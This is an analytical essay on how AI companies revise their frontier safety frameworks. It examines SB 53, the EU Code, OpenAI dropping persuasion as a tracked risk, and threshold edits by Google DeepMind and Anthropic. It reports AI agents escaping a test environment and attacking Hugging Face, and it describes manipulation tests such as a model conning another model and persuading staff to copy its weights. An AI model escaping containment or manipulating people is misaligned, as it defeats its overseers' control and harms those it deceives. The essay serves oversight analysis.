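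A court can also treat a missing explanation as a failure by the agency and strike down the decision. A reader of a safety framework should be more careful, because a change that Halden didn't explain could still be justified. Halden may have kept its evidence private for good reason, or nobody may have thought to write it up.

### What the law requires

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within thirty days. The provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, sets no standard for how good or detailed the justification must be. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A contrived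 reason might therefore break the law, but someone would have to find out that it was contrived. A company may redact what it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

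The European duties are more specific about how companies must explain a revision. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must include a changelog with every update, describing "how and why" the framework has changed, along with a version number and a date. Within five business days of confirming the update, they must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them, so it can compare complete versions even where the public cannot. Their regular assessments must also cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. However, the Code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the underlying EU law in some other way.

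These duties may not apply to the documents that people argue about. Anthropic presents its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires and describes its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. OpenAI has likewise designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. When announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI could apparently remove a promise from the Preparedness Framework without having to justify the removal under California law, as long as the Frontier Governance Framework needed no material change.

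This also makes it harder to judge whether the law has changed how companies explain their revisions. Zhu found that companies disclosed no more of their changes after January 2026 than before. But 86 of the 239 changes after that date come from version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the duty may not have covered.

OpenAI has promised slightly more for its legal document than California law requires. It will publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, and present the update to a board committee. In Europe, however, the document is only a public summary of a fuller framework, so it might not show a change to the full text.

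### One justification, and enforcement so far

The changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Zhu reproduces, shows what a justification published under these rules can look like. The framework took effect with the California law, and the changelog has an entry for each of the three revisions since. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its risk tiers, the levels of danger it uses as thresholds, in all four categories the framework covers, saying this was "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June it revised the threshold for AI that automates research, to reflect the underlying threat better and be clearer in use, and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern". In July it revised the research threshold again, to match a change made sixteen days earlier in its Responsible Scaling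 Policy.

These entries clearly acknowledge the change. They identify the section Anthropic revised and, in June and July, the thresholds. But they don't show whether a threshold went up or down, and the earlier texts are no longer there to compare. Anthropic also gives no facts to explain why its old threat model, its account of how harm might come about, was wrong. The same wording could describe a threshold raised after careful study or one raised to let a model through. The July entry at least points to a document with a redline, where a reader can see the new wording and look for the reason behind it.

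Zhu reads both the Californian and the European duty as allowing entries this brief, and no court seems to have ruled otherwise. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53 (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The European Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). By early December 2026, neither the attorney general nor the Commission appeared to have acted publicly over how a company had justified a revision.

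The biggest case so far rests on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring and its isolated test environments. An OpenAI spokesman answered that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and described the company's response to the incident as extensive and transparent (Boone, 2026, *California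 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit suggests how hard it is to check a company's account of itself, although it is not about a revision. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. The Attorney General of California also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, it could produce the kind of internal record that courts have for agencies but outsiders almost never have for an AI company.

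## Testing the evidence behind a dropped risk category

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Tracked Categories. It announced the change and gave a reason, and over the previous year it had published results from several rounds of persuasion tests. Outsiders can therefore check that reason against a good deal of evidence, which is unusual for a change this large.

### What OpenAI removed

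In its 2023 framework, OpenAI defined persuasion as the risk that a model's writing or conversation would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion, such as a long talk on a voter's doorstep or a polished podcast, is scarce because it takes people a lot of effort. The worry was largely that a model could produce any amount of it for almost nothing. OpenAI set four levels according to how persuasive a model's output was.

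| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | OpenAI could release the model |
| Medium | Like typical human work, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a chat with an ordinary person | OpenAI could release the model |
| High | Like the work of a "country-wide change agent" | No release until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium |
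| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No further development until safeguards brought the risk down to High |

OpenAI wrote that a model at the level of a "country-wide change agent" could dramatically affect elections, but it did not define the term. It thought a Critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The category also covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over information such as passwords. One test OpenAI sketched would check whether a model could persuade OpenAI employees to copy its weights.

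OpenAI said its original categories were an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

### The reason OpenAI gave

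In version 2, OpenAI introduced five criteria that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible account of how the ability would cause severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with so few resources, using the tools of 2021.
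- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI wrote that its framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criterion they fail, though the mention of severe harm suggests that it is severity.

OpenAI explained more fully why it also removed nuclear weapons from the Tracked Categories. It wrote that the expertise needed to build one is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of Research Categories, for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and promised to develop threat models and tests for each of them. Persuasion is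 not on the list, but parts of the old category are, with deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy".

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's blog post announcing the revision, lists the protections the company offered instead: the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI added that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its support for state laws on content provenance (records of where a picture or video came from).

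A ban on campaigning restrains customers and the Model Spec sets rules for models, whereas the old category required OpenAI itself to test its models and hold one back if the measured risk was too high. Provenance records may help expose a faked video, but they do little about a chatbot that argues well.

### What the evidence showed by April 2025

The most careful of OpenAI's tests are in its *GPT-4o System Card*, an August 2024 summary of that model's safety tests. OpenAI pre-registered its thresholds, fixing them before it saw the results. It measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated its text as marginally Medium risk.

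OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races, and rated the voice Low. The model's recordings shifted opinion 78 percent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations shifted opinion 65 percent as much as human conversations did. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero.

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* describes a test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Human graders scored replies by people and by models, but did not observe whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Across 3,000 gradings, a reply from one of OpenAI's recent models had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI still rated deep research Medium,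 partly because it was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign.

The persuasion tests in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from the same month, had no human subjects. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist trying to get another model, GPT-4o, to hand over some of an imaginary $100. It succeeded in 57 percent of conversations, more often than any other model, mostly by asking for two or three dollars. In the other, it tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 72 percent of the time. OpenAI called this performance state of the art and rated it Medium. Both tests measured how well GPT-4.5 could manipulate GPT-4o, which may be much easier or harder to fool than a person.

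In both February documents, OpenAI admitted that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion depends on more than good writing, such as how someone personalises a message, spreads it and repeats it over time. It had noticed that the influence campaigns it caught often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, outside researchers Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Goldman and Kahn cited the study as a reminder that persuasive ability is not dangerous in itself. But it also showed that a short conversation could have a lasting effect on strongly held beliefs, an effect OpenAI's voice study had not found.

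In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards GPT-4's view were 82 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been chance.

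Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had more reassuring results in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They showed political messages from 24 models to nearly 26,000 Americans and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

On this evidence, the best models argued about as well as a competent person, and sometimes better. No public evidence suggested that any model was close to High, though it is hard to be sure without a definition of that level.

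### Applying the five criteria

Persuasion meets OpenAI's **plausible** criterion because a causal path to severe harm is easy enough to describe. A government could use a model to hold millions of private conversations that stir up hatred of a minority, and the resulting violence could kill thousands. The path is long and depends on how the listeners, the police and other politicians react, but OpenAI asks only that someone can identify it.

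Persuasion has a much weaker claim to being **measurable**. OpenAI could measure how convincing a model's writing was, but by its own account the danger also depended on factors the tests left out. A persuasiveness score against GPT-4o does not closely track the risk of mass violence. But OpenAI's biology tests are also only proxies. A strict reading of this criterion could rule out several categories, while a loose one would include persuasion.

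OpenAI's definition of **severe** harm covers only thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or vast economic damage. That leaves out a stolen election and much of what else worried people about persuasion. But the 2023 definition was very similar, covering hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm to "many individuals", and OpenAI thought then that persuasion belonged in the framework. Changing "many" to "thousands" can hardly have excluded it. A model that could make almost anyone act against their own interest would surely qualify under either wording.

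Existing models were far from that, but this also doesn't settle whether dropping the category was justified. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, yet it kept tracking both.

**Net new.** Persuasion probably passes, because OpenAI's test takes account of scale, cost and who is able to do it. In 2021 a government could already hire a building full of people to post propaganda, but no one could hold a separate, well-informed conversation with each of ten million voters for the price of some computing power. OpenAI gave the same reason for tracking persuasion in 2023.

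**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Most influence campaigns don't meet this criterion, because they work slowly and journalists, rival politicians and platforms can expose or answer them while they are running. Even a tainted election can sometimes be repeated. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports alleged a covert campaign on TikTok, and the country voted again the following May. But such a remedy is drastic and depends on people wanting it, and a model at the old Critical level might convince them that nothing had gone wrong.

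OpenAI interpreted the last criterion generously for another category, AI self-improvement, which it tracked partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable" and could have harmful consequences that are hard to predict. The most extreme forms of persuasion could also meet the criterion under that interpretation.

Persuasion therefore most plausibly fails the criteria on measurability and on speed or permanence. OpenAI's explanation points to severity, where its case is weaker.

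### Criteria that arrive with the decision

OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so it is difficult to treat them as independent grounds for the removal. A company that already wanted to drop a category could write a criterion that the category fails.

New criteria can be good, but there should be a reason to accept them apart from the result they produce. One sign of such a reason is that someone else proposed the criteria earlier. OpenAI noted that its criteria drew partly on the framework Meta had published that February, so it did not invent all of them for this occasion. But Meta is a competitor with similar interests, so its agreement is weaker support than a public health agency's would be.

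Another sign of a justified reassessment would be that the company applied its criteria evenly. OpenAI's record is mixed. It also applied them to nuclear weapons and some kinds of autonomy, which it removed from the Tracked Categories, so the criteria were not aimed only at persuasion. But it made those risks Research Categories without doing the same for persuasion, and never explained the difference. It says Research Categories include abilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", which is very close to what it had written about persuasion in February.

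The criteria would also be more convincing if they addressed a problem that OpenAI had already described. In February, OpenAI was concerned that the tests missed some of the ways persuasion becomes dangerous, which suggested that they might understate the risk. Yet in April it concluded that the risk did not belong in the framework. The February concern supports building better tests, or admitting that nobody can yet test for this properly, but not the view that persuasion cannot cause severe harm.

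OpenAI's own rules should have produced a fuller argument. The 2023 framework required any team proposing a change to submit a case to the Safety Advisory Group, summarising the evidence for and against the change. If OpenAI followed this rule, a document exists that gives the reasons for dropping persuasion and the reasons for keeping it. OpenAI had promised to make such reports visible to its board and within the company, but not to the public.

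### What researchers have learned since

Studies published after April 2025 cannot settle whether the decision was reasonable, but they do bear on whether OpenAI should reconsider it.

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Personalising the arguments made little difference, contrary to what OpenAI and many others had expected. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims in their replies, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less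 accurate.

When the researchers combined the most effective methods, they estimated an average shift of about 16 points, or 26 among people who had initially disagreed. In the conversations they followed up, roughly two fifths of the effect remained a month later. These are large effects by the standards of political research, but the participants, unlike voters at home, were paid to focus on the conversations.

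*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. About 2,300 Americans talked to a model arguing for one of the two 2024 presidential candidates. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for political adverts. The model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved around 10 points. The American conversations took place before OpenAI's revision, but the results were not published until December 2025.

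*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) estimates what such persuasion would cost outside an experiment. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. The estimated cost was $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the expense of getting people to talk to a chatbot, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. Ordinary campaigning was still much easier to do on a large scale, though.

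Together, the studies strengthen the case for testing persuasion before release. They show that researchers can measure how much a model persuades people, and that this depends heavily on the model's training. Testing only the standard version could therefore miss most of the danger. But no study has shown a model swinging a national election, and the difficulty of getting people to listen may protect voters more than any safeguard.

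Evidence about the alternative safeguards comes mostly from OpenAI. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. The Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for and who seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operatives used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they also used it to write updates for their bosses.

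The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes how Iranians invented seven Western journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under the fake names. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

Defenders of the 2025 decision can fairly point to these cases. OpenAI had said it would investigate influence campaigns, and it did. In August it had exposed another Russian campaign, which promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. But the Iranian articles had already been published when OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts, and nobody outside the company knows how many campaigns it has missed. OpenAI sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own products, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) acknowledges that operators may use several AI models along with ordinary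 websites and social media accounts.

The campaigns also differ from what the experiments measured. The operatives used ChatGPT for forgery and office work, and apparently did not have it argue with voters one at a time. Their modest success is therefore weak evidence that persuasive conversation is harmless.

### How other frameworks treat manipulation

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on how the company interprets "substantially". The company called the threshold exploratory but decided it was better than having none.

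The final version of the EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes this risk as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The requirement had not been certain. In April, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament worried that the draft had made testing for threats to democracy voluntary.

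OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 accordingly includes harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks and estimates the severity and probability of harm from them, but it does neither for manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The unpublished full version of the framework may contain the missing tiers.

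OpenAI's explanation that manipulation is a "nascent" area is a little surprising from a company that had rated its models on persuasion until 2025.

The two OpenAI frameworks do not quite contradict each other, because the newer one sets a lower threshold. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A manipulation campaign could plausibly meet that threshold without killing thousands. But the newer framework includes manipulation largely because the law requires it, and including it did not restore a pre-release test.

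None of these documents existed in April 2025. They show that a company can keep manipulation in its framework while the science is unsettled, but they don't show that OpenAI had to keep it.

### The best arguments on each side

The best defence of OpenAI is that a safety framework works only if its tests measure the danger. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it seemed reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He thought the risk was hard to assess before release and less clearly defined than that of a biological or cyber attack. The harm depends on who uses the model, how many people they reach and for how long, and OpenAI can observe some of this only after release. A score on an artificial game could even do harm by reassuring people without good reason.

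A short list also gives staff more time for each risk on it. If they spend a month testing persuasion, they have a month less for biology, where a single mistake could kill far more people.

When the revision appeared, Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutions, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies downgrading a risk just as their systems approach it.

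Monitoring also deals mainly with dishonest customers. It is less suited to a model that manipulates people on its own initiative or for its maker's benefit. OpenAI's 2023 category could have covered such a model because it measured the ability to manipulate, regardless of who might use it.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the danger could arrive. OpenAI can monitor for harm and respond if persuasion improves gradually and its effects build up over months, but if a new model or training method brings a sudden jump, monitoring starts too late and only a test before release could reveal the danger in time. The experiments since 2025 make a jump from training look more likely, though they do not show how large it would be.

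### Verdict

The new text clearly binds OpenAI less than the old one. Under the old text, OpenAI could not release a model that scored High on persuasion until safeguards had lowered the risk. Under the new text, OpenAI does not have to test for persuasion, and no level of persuasive ability by itself delays a release. The replacements have value, but none of them contains a threshold. The change had made no practical difference yet, since OpenAI had also released its Medium models under the old rules.

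**Did the evidence at the time support the change?** The evidence supported only part of it. By April 2025, OpenAI had good reason to doubt its persuasion tests, and there was no public evidence that a model had reached the High level. That would have supported moving persuasion to the Research Categories with a promise to develop better tests, but not dropping it from the framework altogether. OpenAI had once called this category part of a minimal set of tripwires. Under the standard that American courts apply to government agencies, it would have to explain what it had learned since then to justify such a reversal, and one sentence about criteria is not enough. On the published evidence, the full removal was not a justified reassessment, though OpenAI's internal case might change that conclusion if released.

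Outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI dropped the category. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI released o3 the day after the revision, but a Medium rating had not stopped OpenAI from releasing earlier models, and there is no public evidence that o3 would have scored higher. The February system cards suggest that staff had been unhappy with the tests for some time.

OpenAI at first seemed to link its work on persuasion to its decision not to offer deep research through its API, the service that lets developers build a model into their own products. It then told reporters that it had worded the passage incorrectly and that the two were unrelated, according to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. After the revision, OpenAI did sell deep research models through the API, as The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports. These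 events fit an honest drafting error as well as they fit a commercial motive, though someone who already suspected that motive would find them telling.

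## Testing whether a capability threshold was raised

A company can also keep a risk category and raise the threshold inside it, sometimes in an edit that it describes as a clarification.

### How a threshold moves without a number rising

Halden's threshold was a score, so a rise from 60 to 80 would be obvious. Most real thresholds are written in words, and a company can raise one by changing a phrase. Suppose Halden had written its biology threshold that way.

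| Old wording | New wording | A model that could now escape |
|---|---|---|
| Helps beginners substantially, for example by doubling their success rate | Helps beginners substantially | One that multiplies their success rate by 2.5 |
| Helps more than a search engine does | Helps more than existing tools do | One far better than a search engine but little better than last year's models |
| Can guide a beginner through the work | Can reliably guide a beginner through the work | One that succeeds four times in ten |
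| Helps with planning or with laboratory work | Two thresholds, with the filter required only for laboratory work | One that helps only with planning |
| Can replace a technician | Can replace a technician at lower cost | One that is expensive to run |

The second edit is the easiest to overlook. A search engine changes little from year to year, while "existing tools" improve with every model Halden releases. Each model could be slightly better than the last without any of them crossing the threshold.

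Any of these edits might still be reasonable. If an AI's help fails six times in ten, a beginner may never finish a long procedure, so "reliably" could describe the danger better than "can". Splitting a threshold can also trigger a safeguard earlier for whichever ability develops first.

### The same-model test

A reader can check whether a threshold was raised by applying the old and new wording to the same model, either a hypothetical one or a real one with published test results. If the model crosses the threshold under the old wording but not under the new, the company has raised the threshold, whatever it calls the change.

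A very weak or very strong model will get the same result under both texts, so the test works best with a model whose result the edited phrase might change. If the edited phrase is "reliably", a suitable model is one that succeeds some of the time.

Vague wording often makes it unclear whether a threshold was raised. In that case, it helps to read each version twice, once as a worried outsider and once as an executive with a launch next week. If both would have had to agree that the model crossed the old threshold, but the executive could deny that it crosses the new one, the new threshold constrains the company less. This weakens the commitment even if the executive never takes advantage of it.

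The reader should then check what the company must do in each case. A company might lower a threshold while removing the safeguard that crossing it used to require.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines them as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. One of them concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0, from February 2025, covered progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, from that September, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu points out that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

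In a hypothetical case, one model brings AI progress to 1.8 times its average pace in 2020–2024, and another brings it to 2.5 times. Progress had already reached 1.5 times that average before either model appeared, perhaps because companies were buying more chips.

| Pace compared with 2020–2024 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0, if "historical" means 2020–2024 | Version 3.0, if "historical" means the most recent pace |
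|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Arguable | Arguable | A rise of 1.2 times, probably not enough |
| 2.5 times | Crosses | Probably crosses, but the company decides | A rise of about 1.7 times, arguable |

The company could now, without contradicting its framework, deny that the faster model crossed the threshold, a denial that would have been difficult under the old wording. The slower model was a borderline case before and is at most a borderline case now.

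Deleting the "2x" example mainly allowed Google DeepMind to act later. The company had given doubling as an instance of substantial acceleration, so the example created a commitment at 2x and above, but none at 1.8x. The company was already free to act earlier, at 1.5x for instance. A defender of the change might answer that "e.g." never bound anyone, just as Zhu treats a list after "for example" as mere illustration. But an example of an amount matters more than an item in a list, because without "2x" readers can't tell how much acceleration counts as substantial.

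The reference period is a separate issue, and probably a more important one. The words "from 2020–2024 rates" were outside the brackets, as part of the rule itself, and gave outsiders a fixed baseline. "Historical rates" could mean any period. If it means the recent past, the pace of AI progress could double several times without crossing the threshold, because each acceleration would become part of the baseline for the next. If it means a longer and slower past, the threshold would be easier to cross. The company could have avoided this ambiguity by naming a period.

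The edit may have had a good reason. Progress could double simply because companies spend more on chips, and a threshold meant to detect AI that improves AI should not count that. But this would justify adding a condition about the cause of the acceleration, not removing the dates. Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the revision as a whole to work with outside experts, lessons from using earlier versions and evolving best practice. None of this explains why either figure had to be removed, and "sharpened" does not seem an accurate description of removing them.

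Version 3.1 followed in 2026 and is stricter in several ways. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the revision, describes two main changes. The company added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but has not yet reached a Critical level. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or private groups. A model just below a Critical level might have required no special action under version 3.0 but would now require some, so the same-model test shows that a threshold was lowered.

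Zhu's counts show the same turn, with 17 weakenings and 7 strengthenings in the move from version 2.0 to 3.0, then 6 weakenings and 10 strengthenings in the move to 3.1. However, the earlier trigger doesn't seem to apply to research acceleration. The headings in version 3.1's section on AI research and misalignment list a Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but only Critical levels for research itself.

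### Anthropic's autonomy threshold

Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often and explained its revisions more fully. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in November, ends with a changelog that goes back to 2023. Anthropic has also published redlines for most of its revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0, which readers have to compare with its predecessor by hand.

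The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would have needed Anthropic's next set of safeguards, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Version 2.0, from October 2024, turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reaches it gets more testing, and Anthropic prepares stronger safeguards faster but does not have to apply them. This change weakened the commitment because the same model is subject to weaker requirements.

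Anthropic announced this openly and explained why. It had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the danger was, and it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first set, called for ASL-3. That reason supports the change, but Anthropic gave its current view without explaining what it had learned in the thirteen months since it wrote the first version.

Before Anthropic changed the policy's text, it had also replaced the placeholder tasks that its first policy named for measuring autonomy. It acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal revision first. Anthropic considered the new tasks a better measure of the same standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That may be true, but only someone with the same model's results on both sets of tasks could check whether the threshold had moved.

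### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that advances AI research, and has since rewritten that threshold four times. The last column of the table is about a hypothetical model that can do a junior researcher's whole job but speeds up AI progress by only a third.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's reason | The imaginary model |
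|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | Fast progress could outrun its ability to assess new risks | Probably crosses |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond ASL-3 | Crosses AI R&D-4 only |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Preset levels had proved ambiguous | Does not cross |
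| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the pace of AI progress, as distinct from researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | Does not cross |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress against two baselines, largely because of AI | To capture the start of dramatic self-improvement | Does not cross |

The biggest step came in version 3.0, when Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 and kept its old definition of AI R&D-5. Anthropic had promised that once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company would write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Williams and Freund noted that this promise was gone in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. They added that the company's new Risk Reports, published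 every three to six months, might contain some of the same analysis. The announcement of version 3.0 discussed ambiguous thresholds at some length but did not mention AI R&D-4.

Version 3.1 looks like a small correction. "Compress two years of progress into one" could have meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the pace of progress. Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling productivity because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. She estimates that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress, and perhaps ten times as fast to keep it doubled.

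On one reading of the version 3.0 threshold, a model that only doubled researchers' output would have crossed it, but that model falls well short of the version 3.1 threshold. Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, while in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. The changelog is more accurate, and readers could see the new wording in the redline.

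By version 3.4 the definition was much longer. It requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still faster acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow ninefold twice in a year, or 81-fold.

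Each added condition makes the threshold harder to cross, and the baseline has also changed. Suppose the pace of progress was 1 in 2018–2024, rose to 1.4 with more computing power, and then rose to 2.2 with AI. The pace has more than doubled relative to 2018–2024, the baseline in version 3.0, but it is only about 1.6 times the new baseline, the fastest pace without AI.

Anthropic has a better case for this change than Google DeepMind has for its own. It wants the threshold to cover AI that speeds up AI development, and in this example much of the acceleration came from elsewhere. In the changelog, Anthropic also addressed a hard case, in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same. The threshold would not count as crossed, because the trend might simply continue. Readers can disagree, since AI would already be doing much of the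 research, but they know what Anthropic decided and why. Some of the wording also favours caution, because Anthropic can act on an expected doubling before observing it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold harder to parse but fine. But he worries about the habit of editing thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to meet a much higher standard for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

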